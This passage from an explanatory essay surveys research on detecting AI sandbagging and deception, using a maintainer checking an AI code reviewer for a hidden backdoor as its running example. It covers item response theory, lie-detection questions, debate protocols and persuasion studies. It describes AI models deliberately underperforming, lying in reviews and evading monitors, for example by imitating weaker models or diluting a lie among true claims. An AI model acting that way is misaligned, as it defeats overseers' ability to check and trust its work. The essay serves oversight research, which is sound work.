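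Cacioli rotated the options in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), to check whether the wrong answers at E and F were just more tempting. Llama chose E for 51% of questions in the original order and 50% after the rotation, although E now held different answers. Its entropy in the original order was 0.681, compared with 0.972 when it answered honestly. However, it kept to the same letter on a given question only 37% of the time, short of the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as the threshold for a fixed position rule.

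The maintainer could look for this kind of shift with little effort, using only the answers. But it has appeared clearly in only one small model under an explicit instruction, and nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would cause a false alarm. The shift would also be smaller in yes/no answers. If a model goes from saying yes half the time to saying it 60% of the time, its entropy falls only from 1 to 0.97 bits.

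A better sandbagger would copy the mistakes of a weaker model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team couldn't do so reliably, and methods that relied only on the models' outputs failed against models that imitated weaker ones. The paper suggests that it may be more practical than detection to train models until they perform at their best, which fixes poor performance whether or not it is deliberate.

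### Missing easy questions and passing hard ones

A sandbagger that chooses its mistakes carelessly may miss easy questions while passing hard ones. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, can measure how odd such a pattern is. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a respondent answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the respondent's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong respondents from weak ones. Testers estimate all three from many respondents' answers.

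Suppose the maintainer plants backdoors in five patches, all with *a* = 1, and gives them to two models with an ability of 0:

| Difficulty of the backdoor | Chance of finding it | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | found | missed |
| −1 | 73% | found | missed |
| 0 | 50% | found | found |
| 1 | 27% | missed | found |
| 2 | 12% | missed | found |

Both models found three of the five, but the first pattern has a 21% chance of occurring and the second only 0.05%. A person-fit statistic turns this comparison into a score, usually by taking the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracting the average for respondents of the same ability, and dividing by the standard deviation. A very low score means the answers don't fit any single level of ability well.

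Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on 196 questions about whether models refuse harmful requests. They imitated sandbagging by telling a model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, so it would look safer than it was. They set the alarm to flag 10% of models answering normally. It flagged 90% of runs in which the model was extra cautious only about its weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which it was extra cautious only when a trigger phrase appeared. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model was extra cautious about everything, because the answers looked like a naturally cautious model's.

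An auditor can catch this uniform kind by comparing the model's performance with its earlier performance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated the model's ability from 40 questions, compared the result with an earlier estimate, and flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two tests caught 94–97% of runs of every kind.

The comparison with the past requires a record of the model answering honestly, which the maintainer may not have. Person-fit needs no such record, but if 1 model in 100 sandbagged selectively, only about 8% of the models it flagged would be sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models that followed a prompt, not models trained to evade detection. A model that closely imitated a weaker one, like those in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, would produce a pattern of answers that is normal for its apparent ability.

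Person-fit, like a calibration test, provides little evidence about a single lie. A model that honestly misses about four backdoors in 200 can miss one more on purpose without standing out.

The order of the scores may also reveal sandbagging. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that prefers dangerous actions but knows that its evaluators will shut it down or retrain it if its total danger score reaches a limit. Otherwise they release it, and it can then act freely. In a simulation of 50 tasks with a lenient limit, the best strategy was to take the most dangerous action for the first five to ten tasks and then use milder ones much more often. An agent incapable of harm would have no reason to change in this way. Dyer and colleagues built a statistical test to distinguish the two kinds of agent, but have tried it only on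 simulated agents.

### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

An auditor can also look for patterns in a model's answers just after a suspected lie. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a fixed list of 48 yes/no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some were about lying in general and some were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. Others had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no or a question in an invented language.

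They asked the questions in parallel, resetting the conversation to the moment after the suspected lie before each one. A logistic regression then weighted each of the 48 answers, added them up and converted the total into a probability that the model had lied. They trained the regression on equal numbers of honest answers from GPT-3.5 and lies that a prompt instructed it to tell.

The results below give the chance that the detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

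| Kind of lie | Result |
|---|---|
| Instructed lies on new topics | above 0.99 |
| Instructed lies about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Lies told to achieve a goal in a role-play, such as selling a phone | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The detector usually did better when it used how strongly the model favoured yes over no, rather than just which one the model chose. When Pacchiardi and colleagues used only the questions without right answers to detect lies about one topic, the detector scored 0.55 with plain answers and 0.99 with the underlying probabilities, so the yes/no format left out most of the evidence in this case.

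The detector seems to have picked up mainly a tendency to go on lying. Its ratings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with how often the model lied in later answers. It could miss a model that had lied once but had instructions to tell the truth from then on. That is a problem for the maintainer, whose model may lie about one patch and nothing else. Pacchiardi and colleagues warned that more capable liars might not be detectable from their answers to unrelated questions.

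The method still works on newer models when they are instructed to lie, but it fails on some other kinds of lying. Cooney and colleagues retrained a 50-question version for each of a range of newer models, using the probabilities of yes and no. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared. The median was 0.81 on instructed lies, and the method tended to work better on more capable models. They also trained models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. On these models the median balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, compared with 0.85 for instructed lies by the models they were built from. The detector also did badly when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide its belief about the user's gender, so training can't be the whole explanation.

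### Detectors that recognise the model

A detector may also appear to work because it has learned something other than deception. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that convert a model's text into a list of numbers and look for signs of sandbagging in them. The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive examples when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model. They had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, and could also tell two models' honest answers apart.

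Suppose the maintainer trains a detector on deceptive reviews from one model and honest reviews from another. The detector may do very well on her test set without being able to tell whether her own reviewer is lying. She needs honest and deceptive examples from the same model, and she should check that the detector finds no difference between two sets of honest reviews. She also has to control for the accuracy of the reviews. Lin and colleagues found that a second, trusted model used as a monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious, which would penalise honest mistakes.

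Lin and colleagues had more success with cross-context consistency, which involves asking the same question in different ways. *Same Question, Different Lies* explains that a model that can't do something fails in a similar way each time, while one that is pretending has to choose how to fail and may choose differently each time. In their tests, the method caught 67% of sandbagging with a 5% false positive rate. A model with a fixed rule for failing, such as imitating a particular weaker model, might still avoid these inconsistencies.

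### Limiting how often the model can give each answer

The maintainer could fix part of the pattern of answers in advance instead of analysing it afterwards. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, show how a quota can make honesty worthwhile. In one example, two people vote on a decision, and each may care about it strongly or only a little. If they disagree, the choice should go to whoever cares more, but then both will always say they care strongly. With many decisions, the organiser can let each person claim to care strongly only half the time, which is how often they really do. Each person then does best to save those claims for the decisions that matter most to them.

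Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this works for a wide range of problems, and that the share of false answers shrinks towards zero as the number of linked decisions grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later had to loosen one of the bounds, but that conclusion still holds. The proof assumes that the decisions are independent, that the organiser knows how often each answer should be true, and that the rule for making decisions is efficient, meaning that no other rule would help one person without hurting another. If someone swaps two of their answers, the others do just as well on average. The swap therefore can't help the person making it, because an efficient rule leaves no way to help one person without hurting another.

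Suppose the maintainer knows that 10% of patches have backdoors, and tells the model to label exactly 10 of every 100 "backdoor". The true number varies by batch, so even an honest model must mislabel about 2.4 patches per batch on average. With 10,000 patches and a quota of 1,000, it would mislabel about 24, or 0.24%.

The quota's effect on a dishonest model depends on the model's goal. If the goal is to get as many patches merged as possible, the model gains nothing by lying, because it gets 90 merges whatever it does. If the goal is to get the backdoors merged, it will label ten clean patches "backdoor" and the ten real backdoors "clean". Without the quota, it would have labeled all 100 patches "clean". A trusting maintainer would merge the ten backdoors either way, but with the quota she would also lose ten good patches. The proof doesn't cover this case because Jackson and Sonnenschein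 assume that each person's preferences depend only on that person's own information. Here, the maintainer's preferences about a patch depend on the model's information, so she is worse off if the model swaps two labels.

The quota can still help her detect lies. Each backdoor that the model lets through leaves it with a "backdoor" label that it must put on another patch. The persuader in the earlier example never had to reject a clean patch. If she asks the model to show her the backdoor in each patch it rejects, it won't be able to do so for a clean one. But an honest model would also have to reject clean patches whenever there were fewer than ten backdoors, which would happen in 45% of batches. A model that wants to get one backdoor through needs only one false rejection, and that would look like a result of the quota.

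A quota would be hard to use on a model whose aim is opposed to the maintainer's, and she probably doesn't know the rate of backdoors. An attacker who sends several backdoors at once would also break the assumption that the patches are independent. Greater capability isn't a difficulty in itself, since the theorem already assumes that everyone plays as well as possible.

### Questionnaires that are hard to lie to

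In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) consider a respondent who wants approval whatever the truth is, but isn't clever enough to work out which answers will get it. In their example, someone wants to accept only scholars interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. If she asks about each field directly, a liar only has to notice that anyone who says no to one field should say yes to the other two.

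She could instead ask about three books, each known only to people interested in a particular pair of fields. A scholar interested in exactly two fields knows one of the books, and a scholar interested in all three knows all of them. An acceptable set of answers therefore contains one yes or three. No answer can be worked out from just one other, so a liar who looks only for links between pairs of answers has to guess. Four of the eight possible sets are acceptable, which gives the liar a 50% chance of passing. A better questionnaire cuts this to one in three. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when many different kinds of people are acceptable, a complex enough questionnaire can reduce the chance almost to zero.

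That protection disappears when the liar reasons a little better. Someone who notices that any two answers about the books determine the third will pass every time. Glazer and Rubinstein also assume that the liar can't work backwards from the questions to the kind of person the questioner wants. A capable AI model could probably do this easily and answer as a scholar of law and economics would. A deceptive reviewer can pass consistency checks the same way. A longer questionnaire wouldn't help much, because the model could answer every question as the same scholar.

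Hiding the purpose of the questions might help for longer. Pacchiardi and colleagues hoped that questions without right answers would be hard even for a sophisticated liar, because it couldn't tell which answers would look honest. But a model might learn which answers the detector classifies as honest if it could query the detector many times, so the maintainer would have to keep the detector private and change its questions regularly.

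## Justifications that can be checked part by part

A bare "yes" gives the maintainer nothing to check, but if the model has to justify its answer in separate claims, she can check a few of them. How well this protects her depends on how many claims must be false when the conclusion is false, and on who picks the claims to check.

### Spot checks

Suppose a justification has *m* steps, one of them is false, and the maintainer checks *k* different steps at random. Her chance of finding the false step is *k*/*m*. If the justification has 200 steps, she has a 5% chance of finding it with ten checks and needs 190 checks for a 95% chance. If 20 of the 200 steps were false, she would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one with ten checks.

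A deceptive model therefore gains by putting its lie in as few steps as possible and adding many true ones. Two of the four claims about the patch were false, so checking one at random would find a false claim half the time. The model could cut that chance to 1% by adding 196 true claims about variable names and formatting.

The model must also write the whole justification before it learns which steps she will check. And she has to make sure that the steps would prove the conclusion if they were all true, because a justification that leaves out line 212 can still be accurate in every step.

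Spot checks work well when a conclusion can be false only if many of the steps supporting it are false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose a model reports that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so the model has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. Checking a random paper from the two-thirds then has at least a 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4 chance of exposing a lie, and checking eleven has a more than 95% chance of exposing at least one. But if the model reports that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single lie is enough to make the conclusion false, and a reviewer would have to check 48 of the 50 to have at least a 95% chance of finding it.

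The claim that a patch has no backdoor is like the 50 papers, because one bad line makes it false.

### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

Mathematical proofs can avoid this weakness. Computer scientists can rewrite a proof as a probabilistically checkable proof, in which any error affects a large share of the text, so a few random checks will probably find it.

Suppose an argument depends on 1,000 conditions that a computer could test, and one of them fails. Testing one condition at random finds the failure one time in 1,000. The checker could instead pick random groups, each with about half of the conditions, and ask whether each group contains an odd number of failures, as in the earlier questions about tampered functions. If any condition fails, the answer is yes for half of all groups, so ten such questions detect a failure 99.9% of the time.

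Answering even one of these questions directly would require testing about 500 conditions. The prover (whoever is trying to convince the checker) therefore writes out a large table of answers about combinations of the facts in the proof, and the checker can work out what it needs from a few entries. The linearity test described earlier shows that nearly all the entries fit a single set of facts, so the prover can't invent each one separately.

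In this simple version, the table is far too long to write down for all but the shortest proofs. The PCP theorem of 1992 showed that any proof a computer can check step by step can be rewritten at a manageable length, in a form where the checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time.

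Ordinary prose doesn't work this way, because a lie about line 212 doesn't affect whether the sentence about network connections is true. To use the theorem, the maintainer would have to turn "no backdoor" into precise conditions that a computer could test. She could do this for part of what she wants to know, such as whether the login rejects every wrong password. But if the model can prove that formally, an ordinary proof-checking program can usually check every step, so she doesn't need to check at random.

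### Paying for an honest count

In a rational proof, the verifier pays the prover in a way that rewards truth, instead of inspecting its work. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) assumes that the prover wants only to maximize its expected reward, and uses a proper scoring rule so that the true answer earns the highest expected reward.

Their main example involves counting. Suppose login codes are 20 bits long, so there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible codes. The maintainer asks how many of them the new version accepts for a test account, and the model answers *y*. She then tries one code at random and pays the model the Brier score for forecasting a *y*/2²⁰ probability that the login accepts it. The true probability is the true count divided by 2²⁰, so the model maximizes its expected payment by reporting the true count.

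She makes only one login attempt and never finds out whether the count was right. The model gives no justification, and Azar and Micali remark that its certificate of correctness has zero length. The same method works for any question about how many cases pass a test, as long as she can run the test on a single case.

It fails against the backdoor, though. With a master code, the login accepts two codes instead of one, so a model that reports one is wrong by 1/2²⁰. Because the Brier penalty is the square of the error, the penalty for the lie is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one trillionth of a point. If she paid a million dollars per point, the lie would lose the model less than a ten-thousandth of a cent in expectation. In general, the penalty for an error of one case among 2ⁿ is 1/4ⁿ, so even a very slight interest in getting the patch merged outweighs it.

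A model with no hidden aim might also skip the counting. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) point out in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* that when a wrong answer reduces the payment so little, a prover may "get lazy" and return a default answer. They show that two provers can fix this for a wide range of yes/no questions. The questioner compares their answers and pays them as a team, and they can't communicate once the questions begin. A wrong final answer then reduces their payment by a fixed amount, however large the problem is. The result still assumes that both provers act only to maximize their payment.

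### An opponent that chooses what to check

Random checks are inefficient because the maintainer doesn't know where to look. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI model looks for a flaw and earns a reward if it wins. The first model splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent picks one that it considers false. They repeat this with each chosen subclaim until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human to judge. With ten subclaims per split and six splits, the human judges only one of the full argument's million smallest steps.

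*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for code review. The opponent says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the code traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The opponent then objects to one step, which calls a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the production system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

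In the maintainer's case, an honest opponent that recognised the backdoor would point to claim 3 and ask her to look for the constant in the released program, and this one check would replace a complete review.

She could also let a weaker model that she trusts ask the questions. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained GPT-4o-mini to question the stronger GPT-4o about short Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. When the two exchanged several messages, the weaker model was around 11% more accurate than when it was trained to judge alone. A debate between two stronger models helped less. Some of the gain probably came from a poorly trained baseline, because a better training method later made the lone judge much more accurate but had little effect on the models that asked questions. Both models are also old now.

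### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate works poorly when one debater knows that the other's argument is wrong but can't tell where. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated. People debating physics problems produced these arguments in early experiments, and the honest side often couldn't identify the faulty step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number *x* that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that *x* isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that *x* is prime. It splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of those claims must be false, but the opponent would have to factor *x* to know which. If it guesses, it picks the right range one time in ten, and after six such splits the chance that it has picked the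 right range every time is one in a million. The dishonest debater can make this argument without knowing where the flaw is either.

The judge can't distrust every argument that an opponent rejects without naming a flaw, because a dishonest opponent could also reject a long, correct argument this way.

Code can also have flaws that nobody can locate. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe a hypothetical patch that puts everything into one giant function. The patch is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer could say where they are.

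An earlier protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the patch, they would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. This gives up one of the main advantages of debate, which is that nobody has to spell out the parts that aren't in dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate

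Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different solution in June 2025. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw, and only has to say how likely it is to be in each place. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original theorem. The corrected protocol would work like this for the patch:

1. One model, the prover, says that the patch is clean. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that it is.
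2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits its claim into subclaims, such as one for each function in the patch.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of true and false ones is.
4. A program draws one combination at random from these probabilities, works out whether the patch would be clean in that case, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if the difference is in the direction it named and loses if it is in the other direction. The estimator's reward is always the opposite of the prover's.
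5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong. That subclaim takes the place of the original claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. When the remaining claim is simple enough, a human judges it, and the program compares the estimator's probability with the human's answer.

Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an estimator can't gain by lying early and telling the truth at the end. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches an answer drawn at random using the estimator's first probability.

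Suppose both models can determine that exactly one of the patch's ten parts is flawed, but not which one. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being sound. The prover has to show that one of these numbers is wrong. If it picks a part at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 because the part is sound and a 10% chance of losing 0.9 because the part is flawed, so on average it gains nothing. In the original form of debate, the opponent would probably have picked a sound part and lost.

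#### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover that knows the right answer to all of its subclaims can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any estimator, where *d* is the number of splits and *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. They also prove that for any prover, honest or not, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to roughly 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover facing an estimator this good therefore does best by answering correctly.

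That estimator needs limited computation beyond the prover's own, but the limit grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few subclaims.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but doesn't give a practical way to build one. The proof's procedure starts with uniform probabilities and keeps correcting them wherever the prover could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure on a hard problem, because each correction depends on the true answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds a similar estimator. The result about dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the protocol will catch a lie about a particular patch.

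#### What stability is for

An argument is *ρ*-stable if small errors in the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, however the errors are related. The argument from two-thirds of the papers has a *ρ* of 4. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be true has a *ρ* of 10, because if one part chosen at random is false, each part is wrong only 10% of the time but the conclusion is always wrong.

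Suppose that all ten parts of the patch are sound and the estimator is dishonest. It gives the patch a 0% chance of being sound, and again gives each part a 90% chance. Its estimate is off by 100 percentage points for the patch but only 10 for each part, so an honest prover gains just 0.1 whichever part it picks. If the estimator spreads its error the same way over three splits, the gain shrinks to 0.001.

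In both cases the estimator gives the same probabilities and the prover can't point to a large error in any of them. When an argument is too fragile, the estimator wins. Honest provers then lose some debates they should have won, but dishonest ones gain nothing from making their arguments fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness rather than safety.

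The requirement may exclude much of what people would want to use debate for. Beth Barnes, who introduced the problem of obfuscated arguments, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the requirement rules out any argument whose steps must all be correct. She also doubted that the protocol solved her original examples. Under the corrected definition, such arguments are still possible, but *ρ* is as large as the number of steps, and the protocol has no advantage over checking steps at random.

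"This patch has no backdoor" is an argument of that kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could make an argument about code more stable by supplying many tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. This works for ordinary bugs, but a thousand tests that try ordinary passwords will all pass on a program with a master password. The tests look like independent evidence, but they all miss the same flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for proofs that a computer can check, and using debate for the rest.

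The two models also need similar knowledge and ability. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving agreed that a much stronger prover could hide things from the estimator. Two copies of the same model would be well matched, but like the proposer and critic discussed earlier, they may both want the backdoor merged. The estimator can then give every subclaim a 99% chance of being true, and the human will probably judge a harmless subclaim.

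#### Random checks with better odds

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the corrected theorem, published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the second debater shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from how the conclusion depends on each one. If the original claim is false, the chosen subclaim is false with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

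The chances multiply with each split. Suppose that each claim rests on 99 papers, the argument has three levels, and *ρ* is 4 throughout. One run finds a false claim at the bottom at least one time in 4³ = 64, so 191 runs find one at least 95% of the time, although the full argument has 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom. The second debater doesn't need any idea where the flaw is, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average.

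Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the debaters learn about the claims only by asking for human judgments. Finding a flaw then takes on the order of *ρ*^*d* judgments. If a patch is clean only when all of its parts are, that is as many judgments as there are parts, so the maintainer saves no work over reading the whole patch. To save work, she needs an opponent that can recognise a backdoor without relying on human judgments.

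#### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. The models were very small by current standards, with between one and eight billion parameters. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the provers' rewards stayed near or below zero. In one sample debate, the subclaims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator gave answers close to 50% at every level.

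Guan and Hou blame their results on a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how training changes a model, but they don't think the results refute the theory. Their setup can't separate that explanation from a lack of ability. They also trained the estimator directly on correct answers rather than on the protocol's rewards, and used shallow debates with no deliberately obfuscated arguments. Whether the protocol can defeat obfuscation in practice therefore remains untested.

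### Judging a reply claim by claim

A simpler procedure has had more success. In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to build the best lie detector for AI models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led for most of the month with a method that had a small trusted model read transcripts from models three to thirteen times its size. The judge was Qwen 3.5 9B, and it worked in three steps:

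1. It answered the user's question itself, with the suspect model's final reply hidden.
2. It saw the reply and rewrote it as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out hedging, emphasis and filler, without yet judging them.
3. It decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive, following an instruction to call it deceptive if even one claim was confidently stated but false. It did this twice, with the order of the two options swapped.

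Hiding the reply at first prevents a persuasive explanation from influencing the judge's own answer. Removing the filler spares the judge from reading it, just as the maintainer would want to be spared those 196 claims about formatting.

The scores below use the same measure as the results for unrelated questions, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Iris and Notus were the contest's two validation datasets, and the organisers supplied the simple judge as a baseline.

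| Method | Iris | Notus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| EleutherAI's judge | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Nearly all of the improvement came on Notus, where the simple judge did little better than chance. When the detector had to give a definite verdict on Notus, its balanced accuracy was only 76%. Adding signals from the suspect model raised the average score from 0.93 to 0.945. These figures may be somewhat too high, because teams could submit new versions every 30 minutes and see how they scored on these datasets.

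It isn't clear how much splitting the reply into claims contributed, and a more knowledgeable judge may matter at least as much as a better procedure. On the last day, the team SAIN overtook EleutherAI with a score of about 0.95, using a specially trained judge that read each transcript once. Another team had reached a balanced accuracy of 90% in the first week, when EleutherAI was at 71%, but the organisers disqualified it for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed.

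EleutherAI found direct evidence for this in another test. The researchers chose 60 trivia questions that a suspect model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each one with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know the answer. This was a lie only for the first 60. Three judges could still partly tell the lies from the honest replies, with scores of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question did better, at 0.82. The judges seem to have judged whether the suspect could answer a question by whether they could answer it themselves.

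That assumption works for trivia because models learn from much of the same text. It doesn't help the maintainer, because no model saw the new patch in training and the suspect model reads code better than any judge she trusts. Her judge can still split the review into claims, but she has to give it another way to check them, such as letting it build the released program and search for the constant.

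The method also treats an honest mistake as a lie, since it checks whether claims are false, not whether the suspect believes them. This matters little when she is deciding whether to merge, because a false claim about line 212 is a good reason to wait even if it was an honest mistake. EleutherAI was more worried about deception that involves no false claims, such as when a model working on a long task leaves something out or gives a distorted account of the evidence.

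## How detailed reports mislead their readers

Splitting a justification into claims protects the maintainer only if someone checks each one. If nobody does, the false claim that the constant on line 212 never reaches the released program gives the maintainer one more reason to merge the patch.

### Wrong labels with and without reasons

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats directly. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI system's opinion of the statement and could change their answer. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others saw the label followed by a reason. About half of the opinions were wrong. The 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations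 Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, reports 23,840 ratings from 1,192 participants, roughly half of whom rated news headlines while the rest rated trivia. The published paper focuses on the 589 people who rated headlines.

GPT-3, an early language model, generated the reasons by completing sentences that began "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers generated ten reasons for each of 40 headlines, used a program to favour relevant and less repetitive ones, and checked the facts and logic by hand. They kept one honest and one deceptive reason for each of 28 headlines. People therefore saw the better reasons from a weak model, and a current model could probably write more convincing ones.

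The regression in the paper implies these average ratings after people had seen the AI's opinion:

| Headline | Right label | Right label with reason | Wrong label | Wrong label with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

People still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones after seeing a wrong label alone, but they found the false headlines more believable when the wrong label came with a reason.

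In Danry and colleagues' study, a wrong label alone moved the average belief rating by 0.71 points for false headlines and 1.01 for true ones, and adding a deceptive reason moved it by another 0.25 in each case. They report the added effect of deceptive reasons as 0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones, which makes it look larger than it was, because both numbers are interaction terms that compare one effect with another. For false headlines, a reason raised belief by 0.25 when the label was wrong and lowered it by 0.07 when the label was right, and the difference between those effects is 0.32. For true headlines, a reason lowered belief by 0.25 when the label was wrong and raised it by 0.15 when the label was right, a difference of −0.40. The reported −0.72 is the difference between −0.40 and 0.32.

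Honest reasons also helped, widening the gap between the ratings of true and false headlines by 0.22 points, while deceptive reasons shifted it by 0.50 points in the wrong direction. If people reacted the same way regardless of the share of deceptive opinions, reasons would help on average as long as that share stayed below about 31%. But the maintainer could still lose her server to a single deceptive review.

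Deceptive reasons also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. An honest opinion often has less to change because it agrees with what the reader already thinks, so this difference doesn't show that lies are more convincing in themselves. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

On trivia, adding reasons made no significant difference, because the labels were persuasive enough on their own. After a wrong label alone, people rated false statements 3.48 on average and true ones 2.43. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less convincing. But participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines. If that was the cause, a bare yes may also be enough to mislead the maintainer, since she can't judge the code herself.

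#### Whether the logic matters

Danry and colleagues call a reason logically valid if the label must be right whenever the reason is true. "The patch changes three functions" is true, but it is not a valid reason for calling the patch clean. "No login succeeds without the account's own password" would come much closer to being valid, although it is false.

For false headlines, people were less likely to believe deceptive reasons that were logically invalid. For true headlines, validity made almost no difference. The coefficient for false headlines is −0.35, but it is an interaction term, and the table behind it implies a smaller difference in average ratings (2.58 with valid reasons and 2.35 with invalid ones). The preprint mistakenly describes this result as an increase in belief, and the published version corrects the wording.

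Even the result for false headlines is uncertain. The paper describes an analysis of people who saw reasons, but its table includes all 11,780 headline ratings. About half of these came from people who saw only labels, so some of the difference may come from the headlines rather than the logic of the reasons.

The maintainer has to check a review's logic anyway for spot checks to work. Checking the logic would expose a careless liar, but a capable one can give a valid argument with a false premise. She also shouldn't rely on her own judgement to notice the false premise. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected by deceptive reasons, and those who said they knew more about a false headline's topic were barely less affected.

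### More claims and less accuracy

GPT-3's reasons were only a sentence or two long. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested whole conversations, in which 19 language models tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

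The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values worked less well. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

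When told to use facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions, but the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. People who talked to the fact-heavy version therefore heard about ten false claims instead of about two.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The result fits another of their findings, that smaller open models became both more persuasive and less accurate when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. A developer who rewards reports that readers find convincing could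 also end up with more persuasive but less accurate reports, even if no person or model intends to deceive.

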